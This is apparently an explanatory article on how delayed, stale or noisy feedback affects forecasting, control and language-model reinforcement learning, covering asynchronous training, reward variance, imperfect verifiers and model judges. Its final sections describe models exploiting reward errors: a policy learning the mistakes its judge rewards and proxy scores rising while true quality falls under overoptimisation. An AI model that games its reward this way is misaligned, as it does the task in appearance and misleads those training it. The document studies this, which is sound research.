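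In the analysis, the delay, D, is the number of predictions the forecaster makes before an outcome arrives, so a week's delay in a busy shop can mean a D in the millions. N is the number of different items, such as books. In the worst case, the forecaster makes D predictions about each new book before seeing its first outcome. If it ignores the proxy, it makes about D × N predictions without feedback on the book in question, and its regret grows in proportion to D × N.

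The factorisation assumption is that the proxy contains everything the item can reveal about the outcome. If two customers are both on page 100 after a day, they are equally likely to finish, whichever books they are reading. The forecaster can then split the problem:

P(outcome | item) = Σ P(outcome | proxy) × P(proxy | item),

where the sum covers every possible value of the proxy. Suppose 60% of a new book's readers pass page 100 on the first day. Across the whole shop, 80% of such readers finish, compared with 20% of the others. The forecast for the new book is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, and the shop can make it on the second day.

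The shop needs the slow outcomes only to learn how reading on the first day relates to finishing, and every book contributes to that estimate. Regret therefore grows as D + N. With a D of 1,000 and an N of 500, the sum is 1,500 and the product is 500,000. The actual reduction in regret is smaller than the gap between these figures, because the full formula also multiplies by the number of possible proxy values and outcomes.

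The assumption fails if, for example, readers who reach page 100 of a thriller are more likely to finish it than readers who reach page 100 of a textbook. Mann and colleagues therefore built a second version of their factored forecaster, adding a correction that is based on the item itself and improves as real outcomes arrive. They compared both versions with a direct forecaster that ignored the proxy.

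The first test used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The forecasters had to predict whether a project would receive at least three commits (saved changes) in the next three weeks. The proxy was whether it received none, one or more than one in the first week. The forecasters made one prediction every ten minutes, so each outcome arrived 3,024 predictions late. After four and a half weeks, the researchers switched from quiet projects to busy ones, and the factored forecasters recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct one. The version without the correction kept a higher error, because quiet and busy projects with the same number of commits in the first week had different chances of reaching three.

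The second test used records from an online marketplace. The forecasters predicted whether customers would use an item more than once and still have it after seven days, and the proxy was the same information after two days. When five new items appeared each day, both factored forecasters had lower regret than the direct one. When the mix of items changed slowly, the direct forecaster beat the uncorrected factored one and did about as well as the corrected one.

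In simulated tasks where the proxy was pure noise, the uncorrected factored forecaster usually had much higher regret than the direct forecaster, because it could base its forecasts only on that noise and so couldn't tell good items from bad. When a quarter of the proxy values were noise, the factored forecaster could still have lower regret than the direct one if many predictions for the same item came in a row.

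These comparisons hold time constant, since all the forecasters made the same predictions over the same period and the proxies were already in the records. But the forecasters only predicted what people would do, and nobody measured whether better forecasts led to better recommendations. Both real proxies were early measurements of the behaviour that decided the outcome, which probably made them more informative than most proxies.

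### Corrections that overshoot

In a shower with a long pipe, the water that reaches the bather left the tap some time ago. Let x(t) be how many degrees too hot the water is as it leaves the tap at step t, and suppose it takes d steps to arrive. The bather feels the temperature perfectly and corrects a fraction k of the error:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

Without delay, a k of 1 removes the whole error in one step. This is what happens with a one-step delay when the water starts 10 degrees too hot.

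| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −14 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −10 | −11.6 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | −1.3 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | −10.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | −10 | −25.5 |

With k = 1, the tap is at the right setting after one step. But the bather still feels the old hot water and turns the temperature down by another 10 degrees.

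The error settles to zero only if k is positive and below 2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1))). Substituting x(t) = rᵗ into the rule gives rᵈ(1 − r) = k. At the upper limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so r = e^(iθ) for some angle θ. The left side then has size 2·sin(θ/2) and angle (d + ½)θ − π/2. Since k is positive, that angle must be a multiple of 2π, and the smallest positive θ is π/(2d + 1). One full swing therefore takes 2(2d + 1) steps, which is six in the middle column of the table.

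A stricter limit, dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹, applies if the bather wants to avoid overshooting altogether.

| Delay in steps | k must stay below | Largest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

A perfect but late reading therefore forces the bather to make small corrections. A bather who keeps track of earlier corrections can allow for those still in the pipe, but only by knowing how much each turn of the tap changes the temperature. (A quick controller working alongside a slow one can also help.)

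In *PipeMare*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derived the same limit for neural networks. They split a network's layers among many processors, which keeps every processor busy but bases each correction on slightly old parameters. Here k is the step size times the curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as a parameter moves away from its best value. In their simulation with k = 0.2, a delay of ten steps made the error grow without bound, as the table predicts. The formula also matched the point at which a linear regression with 12 variables became unstable.

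An immediate but noisy reading can be better than a perfect but late one. Suppose other taps in the house shift the shower's temperature at every step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A bather who feels the water five steps late can't yet have corrected the last six shifts, so the average squared error is at least 6. With an undelayed thermometer at the tap whose noise has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the bather can reduce that to 4.5 by correcting a fraction k = 0.22 of the measured error at each step. In general, an immediate, unbiased reading is better than a perfect one delayed by d steps if the standard deviation of its noise is less than √(d(d + 1)) times that of the shifts, or about 5.5 times for a delay of five steps.

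### Learning from an older model's answers

In synchronous training, the simplest way to train a language model on its own answers, the model writes a batch of answers and training waits for the last one before updating the model. In an example from the slides for *AReaL* (2025), one answer takes two hours and holds up a batch in which most answers take ten minutes. *AReaL* describes an asynchronous system that avoids this wait by having some processors keep writing answers while others update the model. An answer's staleness is the number of updates between the version of the model that wrote it and the version trained on it.

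Delay can leave a model training on answers from an older version of itself. The scores can still be accurate, since a correct sum stays correct, but the answers no longer represent what the current model does. If the old version used a certain method in 50% of its answers and the current one uses it in 5%, the method appears ten times too often in the data. A trainer can reduce this bias by giving those answers a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. But a method that has become ten times more common needs a weight of 10, so a few old answers strongly influence the update and make it noisier. Many training methods limit the weights, which leaves some of the bias in place.

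*AReaL* compares synchronous and asynchronous training with the same number of machines and the same number of updates.

| Parameters | Hours, synchronous → asynchronous | Score, synchronous → asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.0 → 14.8 | 42.0 → 42.2 |
| 7 billion | 57.7 → 25.4 | 63.0 → 63.1 |
| 14 billion | 48.8 → 21.9 | 56.7 → 58.1 |
| 32 billion | 51.1 → 31.1 | 61.2 → 61.0 |

The first two scores are for competition mathematics and the other two are for programming. Asynchronous training reached about the same scores 1.6 to 2.8 times faster than a synchronous variant of AReaL. A separate synchronous system, verl, was faster than that variant, and asynchronous training was 1.5 to 2.3 times faster than verl, based on estimated times for verl.

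These runs limited staleness to eight updates for mathematics and four for programming. They also used a correction that weights old answers and limits how far each change can move the model from its latest version, instead of from the version that wrote the answer. Another experiment with the smallest model shows why both the staleness limit and the correction matter. These are the scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 250 updates.

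| Maximum staleness | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | not needed |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Without the correction, the score at a staleness of four is very low, and lower than at eight, which suggests that uncorrected runs are erratic as well as worse on average. With the correction, the drop in score is small up to a staleness of eight updates and clear at 16.

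*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that training on stale data could collapse without correction. The experiments used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average scores. A model with 1.7 billion parameters collapsed at about update 220 with a staleness of 8, at 150 with 16 and at 130 with 32. Before each collapse, successive updates began to point in similar directions, so their errors accumulated. The paper's correction shrinks the part of an update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too alike. At a staleness of 16, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 47.0% on seven sets of mathematics problems without the correction and 54.0% with it, compared with 54.4% for synchronous training. The correction recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to stale data, but the comparison doesn't measure how many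 hours the staleness saved.

Training on answers from an outdated model also has a limit much like the shower's. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) copied the latest model to the processors that write answers only once every S updates. They varied S and the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. Two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, stayed stable when S × η was at most 1.6 millionths and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 millionths. Keeping training stable after doubling the interval therefore meant roughly halving the learning rate. The mechanism may differ from the shower's, since the paper attributes the collapse to drift in one direction, whereas the shower's temperature swings back and forth.

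A lower learning rate can also just postpone collapse. Among the Llama runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, from 32 updates at the highest rate to 320 at the lowest. A run that is still improving after 200 updates may therefore be unstable. Most settings had only one run, but three repetitions at the longest interval gave the same collapse times.

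Smaller updates can offset some of the time that asynchronous training saves. In *RLAX* (2025), a looser limit on staleness cut the average time per update from 75 to 45 seconds, and the model improved more per hour. In a separate test with a smaller model and only ten training samples, high staleness slowed learning. *COPC* (2026) reports that its correction still worked with answers 64 updates old and made training 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous version.

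### Stale answers are also longer

Answers that take longer to write are more likely to be out of date by the time they are finished, which complicates comparisons between fresh and stale data. In *DORA* (2026), fresh answers were right 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%. But hard problems tend to need long answers, and the typical stale answer was 47% longer. The gap disappeared in comparisons between problems of similar difficulty. This shows that stale answers are not worse in themselves, but not that a model learns equally well from them.

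Discarding all old answers would remove many of the long ones, and with them much of the practice on hard problems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from that which builds up while the finished answer waits for training. A developer can reduce the waiting without cutting long answers short. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests its correction with fixed delays and with more realistic delays that depend on an answer's length.

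These problems matter more as models take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

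These lengths are how long human experts take, and a model may finish much sooner. But long tasks can require many steps, some of which involve waiting for a program to run. At the average pace of the smallest model in *AReaL*, about 3.6 minutes per update, the result of a four-hour task would arrive about 68 updates out of date. At the largest model's pace of 31 minutes per update, it would arrive about eight updates out of date.

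An early check could shorten the wait for feedback. If an agent's program fails to compile after ten minutes, the trainer can learn something without waiting four hours for the final result. But the check is useful for new tasks only if it predicts their final results about as well as it did for earlier tasks.

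## How accurate must a reward be to train a language model?

Reward models and verifiers can score an answer within seconds, so developers who train with them avoid most of this delay but have to accept errors. The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies in which a more accurate reward model didn't always produce a better language model, and offers an explanation.

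### Correct rankings with scores too close together

The explanation depends on reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's many possible answers to one prompt. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them in the same order as one that scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but its reward variance is 1,600 times smaller.

Training shifts probability towards answers that score above the average. In the simplest kind of policy, each possible answer y has its own adjustable number, and raising that number makes the answer more likely. The average reward then changes at a rate of

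π(y) × [r(y) − r̄],

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its score and r̄ the average score. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, the rate for the better one is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.005, and training moves 40 times more slowly although the ranking is the same. The objective is then nearly flat, so no small change to the policy makes much difference to the reward. The reward model may separate other answers sharply, but that helps little if the policy hardly ever writes them.

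Multiplying all the scores by 40 would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put every reward model on the same scale before comparing them. The important difference between the models is then how widely they spread their scores across the answers the policy is likely to write.

They prove that the time the average reward takes to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to

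V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly, but they show that it can't do so when V is small. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives only a minimum time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

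They also prove that, for the simplest kind of policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one works well. The inaccurate reward might give a high score to one good answer and rank all the others backwards. Training would then quickly make the good answer more common, as long as the policy already writes it occasionally.

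Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true objective. They trained five proxies on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many training examples came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth reward by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table lists three of the proxies and the two perfectly accurate rewards, ArmoRM and the version with closer scores.

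| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all examples from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, scores closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.111 improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies, including one with 66% accuracy and a variance of 0.630. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But the proxies' gains levelled off sooner, and with enough training on a proxy, the true reward can start to fall.

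After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of rewards, since one was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Variance and accuracy combined had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. All the rewards were used for the same number of epochs, so the experiment compares how quickly they improved the policy over equal amounts of training. It doesn't account for the resources needed to produce each score, and the "true" reward came from another reward model that also answered quickly.

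A reward model that suits one language model may not suit another, because reward variance depends on what the language model writes. The researchers trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in the true reward.

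The argument doesn't apply if the developer uses the reward model only to choose the best of N answers. That choice depends on the ranking alone, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

### How random errors weaken the signal

A verifier marks each answer 1 or 0, so its scores can't bunch together in this way, but some of them are wrong. Suppose it accepts right answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b, so that Youden's index J is a − b. If a share s of the model's answers are right, the average reward is b + Js. Subtracting this average leaves, in expectation,

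J(1 − s) for a right answer and −Js for a wrong one.

A perfect verifier would give right answers 1 − s and wrong answers −s. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. For example, if the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones (a = 0.9, b = 0.2, J = 0.7), and half the answers are right, a right answer earns 0.35 above the average instead of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also shows that the expected reward is J times the true reward plus a constant.

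Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run with GRPO. After subtracting the average reward for a group of answers, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η sets the speed of learning, then in the simplest case

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Apart from the minus sign, everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At zero, there is no systematic change. Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final result. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to get there. A problem the model never solves stays unsolved in all three cases, because there is no right answer to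 reinforce.

They checked this by adding errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Over two epochs, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, but the model did not reach the same accuracy at every positive J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists this work's scores at a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

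### Does noise change only the speed?

Part of that gap may be unfinished learning, since the theory implies that the last errors disappear slowly. If a verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With random false negatives, it falls only as 1/t, so cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes ten times as much training instead of about three times. The rates differ because the scores are divided by σ. When nearly every answer is right, a perfect verifier's scores barely vary, so σ is small and dividing by it enlarges the few differences that remain. Random rejections keep σ large, which limits this effect.

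Noise can also change the end point itself. Many developers add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength λ, the policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(J/λ). Suppose a model starts at 50% and λ is 0.25. A perfect verifier leads to 98% right answers, while one with a J of 0.3 leads to 77%, however long training lasts. With a λ of 0.05, both would lead to more than 99%, so this loss is serious only if the penalty is strong. (GRPO's division by σ would change these figures.)

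In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran the most careful test so far of how much reward error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. For each problem, with probability p, they reversed every test result for all 16 answers, so J = 1 − 2p. They tested the model on 90 other problems, which were scored without errors. The untrained model scored 0.487, and the best score from training without errors was 0.900. The table shows how many percentage points below 0.900 the other runs' best scores were.

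| Reversed groups | J | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −1.24 | −5.9 to +3.5 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.63 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 15% | 0.7 | −0.81 | −2.6 to +1.0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.42 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 25% | 0.5 | −1.66 | −3.2 to −0.1 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.05 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.34 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | −30.14 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

Some runs lasted longer and so had more chances to reach a high score, but averaging two fixed evaluations late in training gave similar results. By that measure, the loss was under 1 point with up to 20% noise and about 2 points at 30%. At 20%, the interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. These results make large losses from moderate noise unlikely here, but they don't prove that such noise is harmless. Each setting had only three to six runs, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty from using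 the same 90 problems. Even at a J of 0, the model improved on its starting score because a separate penalty for answers without code remained correct.

The theory predicts that training with 40% noise needs about five times as many steps. The runs were shorter than that, so they can't show whether the 8-point gap would have closed. A developer with a fixed budget loses those points even if longer training would recover them.

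Other experiments found larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points when El Mansouri and colleagues reversed individual rewards at random. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty, and didn't limit how far each update could move the model. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

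Cai and colleagues trained a small model with a verifier whose errors depended on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones, such as decimals. J was therefore 0.75 for safe formats and 0.35 for risky ones. Both values are positive, yet training lowered the model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 20.3% to 17.6%. A single J can't describe a verifier whose error rates vary from answer to answer.

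Some of the evidence that training tolerates inaccurate rewards may also reflect the choice of model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Its accuracy on the competition problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

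### Errors that a whole group shares

Plesner and colleagues also varied which results they reversed together, always with a probability of 10%. These are the best scores.

| What they reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all 16 answers | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all 16 answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
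| One test for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors on single answers did more harm than errors shared by all the answers to a problem. This difference appeared in both models, but its size is uncertain because most of these settings had only one or two runs.

GRPO learns only from the differences between rewards within a group. Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every difference but not its size. If 10% of groups are reversed, those groups give the opposite of the correct update and the rest give the correct one, so the average update is 80% as large as the correct one and has the same direction. If errors instead affect individual answers independently at the same 10% rate, a group of 16 has only a 19% chance of containing no errors.

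The average reward for each answer is the same in both cases, so the harm must come from how GRPO uses the rewards. Suppose all 16 answers are right. If the verifier accepts or rejects them all, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. If it rejects one, that answer's reward is almost four standard deviations below the group's average, and training pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. As the model improves, more of its groups contain only right answers, so this can happen more often. Plesner and colleagues derived the result for whole groups but don't claim that it proves which kind of error is worse.

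Two verifiers with the same error rates can produce different updates. In a second design, the researchers drew false positives and false negatives separately for each group. If both rates are 30%, the update is correct 49% of the time and reversed 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the verifier gives every answer the same mark, so there is no update. With a single draw at 30%, the update is correct 70% of the time and reversed 30% of the time. The average update is the same in both designs, but separate draws halve the variance.

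Real verifiers' errors also tend to cluster on particular questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model met a problem, whereas a real checker that can't read a problem's reference answer will fail on that problem every time. If it rejects every answer, training on the problem wastes computation, and if it reverses the verdicts, it teaches the model the same mistake in every epoch.

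### When a rough verifier is worth using

In most of these experiments, researchers added errors to a good verifier and trained for about as long as before, to measure how much inaccuracy training could tolerate. The noisy verifier saved no time or money, so the results don't show that a faster, less accurate one would have been the better choice. That choice depends on how many more answers training would need with the less accurate verifier.

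The signal from each answer is proportional to J. The random error in an update based on n answers is proportional to √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the average reward. To make the signal stand out as clearly as with a perfect verifier, a developer needs more answers by a factor of about

q(1 − q) / [J² × s(1 − s)].

When the model is right about half the time, q(1 − q) and s(1 − s) are both close to 1/4, so the factor is about 1/J². If J is 0.7, the factor is about two. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' figure of 1/J for training steps, because a run with 1/J times as many steps accumulates more random error, and keeping that error down takes 1/J times as many answers in each step.

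The rough verifier therefore saves money only if it more than halves the total cost of generating and checking an answer. Suppose generating an answer costs 2 cents, a careful check 10 cents and a rough check half a cent. One carefully checked answer then costs 12 cents, and two roughly checked ones cost 5 cents. If generating an answer costs 20 cents instead, one carefully checked answer costs 30 cents and two roughly checked ones cost 41. Even a free check with a J of 0.7 saves money only if the careful check costs more than generating the answer. Rough checks are therefore most useful for short answers that an expert would otherwise have to read, and least useful for an agent that works for hours on a task that a good test suite can check in a minute.

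The factor can be far from two when right answers are rare. These are the values for three verifiers, each with a J of 0.7.

| Right answers | Only false negatives | Both, equally | Only false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 27 | 44 |

If 1% of answers are right and the verifier accepts 30% of wrong ones, there are about 30 false positives for every true success. A verifier that rejects 30% of right answers but accepts no wrong ones does much less damage. This probably helps explain why false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, where the model failed most problems. On problems the model nearly always solves, false negatives do more damage.

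### Rule-based checkers and model judges

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known answer, which takes very little computation. A judge is a language model that classifies the answer as right or wrong. It is slower but can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted no wrong answers on a set of competition problems and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of 0.90. A judge on the same set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.50. If these errors were random and half the answers were right, training with the judge would take about three times as many answers as training with the checker, and each check would take more compute.

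Rule-based checkers do worse when answers can take many forms. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58% of right answers. Their results also depend heavily on their settings. Four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. Unit tests usually make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Judges also vary, and one rejected 39% of right answers but accepted only 2% of wrong ones.

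Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with judges that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 while the marks the judge gave kept rising. A model can learn to make the mistakes that its judge rewards, as another section discusses. Each result comes from a single run. In another comparison in the survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than when it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. These thresholds are specific to that experiment, and accuracy doesn't show which kinds of error a judge makes.

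A developer can also use rules first and a judge second. Cai and colleagues used TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. One version changed the reward when TinyV judged an answer correct. Another used TinyV's checks on a random sample of rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate, f (the share of right answers that the rules reject), and corrected the training update. The correction gives rejected answers a weight of f − 1 and accepted ones a weight of f, so the developer doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. With f = 0.2, the weights are −0.8 and 0.2, and the average weight of a right answer is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The average for a wrong answer is −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. On average, training then neither rewards nor penalizes right answers, but it makes wrong ones less likely,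 which raises the share of right ones.

These are average accuracies on the six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Untrained | Rules | Judge | Appeals | Appeals with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

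Training with the rules worked better than training with the judge every time, and for the Llama model the judge was worse than no training. Appeals without the correction worked worse than plain rules for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers along with the right ones that the rules had rejected. Appeals with the correction worked best in every case.

These comparisons use the same training settings but don't equalise training time. Gupta and Joshi report the extra time for two similar methods. Consulting TinyV only after the rules reject an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step, while another combination of rules and a judge added 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time. To know whether the second is worthwhile, one would have to train with the rules alone for 25.7% longer as well. A more accurate checker doesn't always help much.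 xVerify was far better than a standard rule-based checker at classifying answers but improved training by only 0.8 points.

A judge's error rates can also change as the model improves. In an experiment outside training, a judge without access to the right answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes look more convincing. If the same happens during training, a judge's J could start well above zero and fall close to zero by the end.

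## When does a learner turn the errors of a fast signal against its purpose?

A developer who measures a judge's error rate before training learns how accurately the judge scores the model's answers at that point. Training then changes those answers by favouring high scores. An answer can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so training makes both kinds more common.

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has the same effect without any training. Suppose a model writes N answers to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. The last column of the table also assumes that one answer in 1,000 is only average but contains a phrase that wrongly gives it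 a score of 10.

| Answers | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Winner's quality, noise and flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

If the scores are merely noisy, the winner's score overstates its quality, as it did for the baker's winning recipe, but choosing from more answers still helps. The flaw hardly matters among ten answers, but a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes an answer with the phrase, and the winner is then no better than a random answer. A developer who checked 100 random answers beforehand would have a 90% chance of missing the flaw.

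### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which further optimisation does harm. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the larger model. They optimised a language model against each proxy, either by picking the best of N answers or by reinforcement learning. The proxy's scores kept rising, while the true scores rose and then fell.

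They measured the distance from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K. For each answer the new policy writes, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the starting model, and K is the average. For the best of N answers, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d = √K, the gain in true score was

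d(α − βd) for the best of N, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α represents the gain from optimisation and β the growing loss from the proxy's errors. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the true score fell. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Four times as much new data helped a lot, but going through the same data four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

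Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the true score would keep rising under it.

The experiment shows how much each proxy can be optimised before it becomes unreliable. It doesn't compare fast and slow signals at equal time or cost, because the researchers optimised only against the proxies.

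Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as the true objective. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the number of comparisons, M, from which the reward model learns. In their formula, the gain in the true objective is roughly proportional to

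√min(ln M, K).

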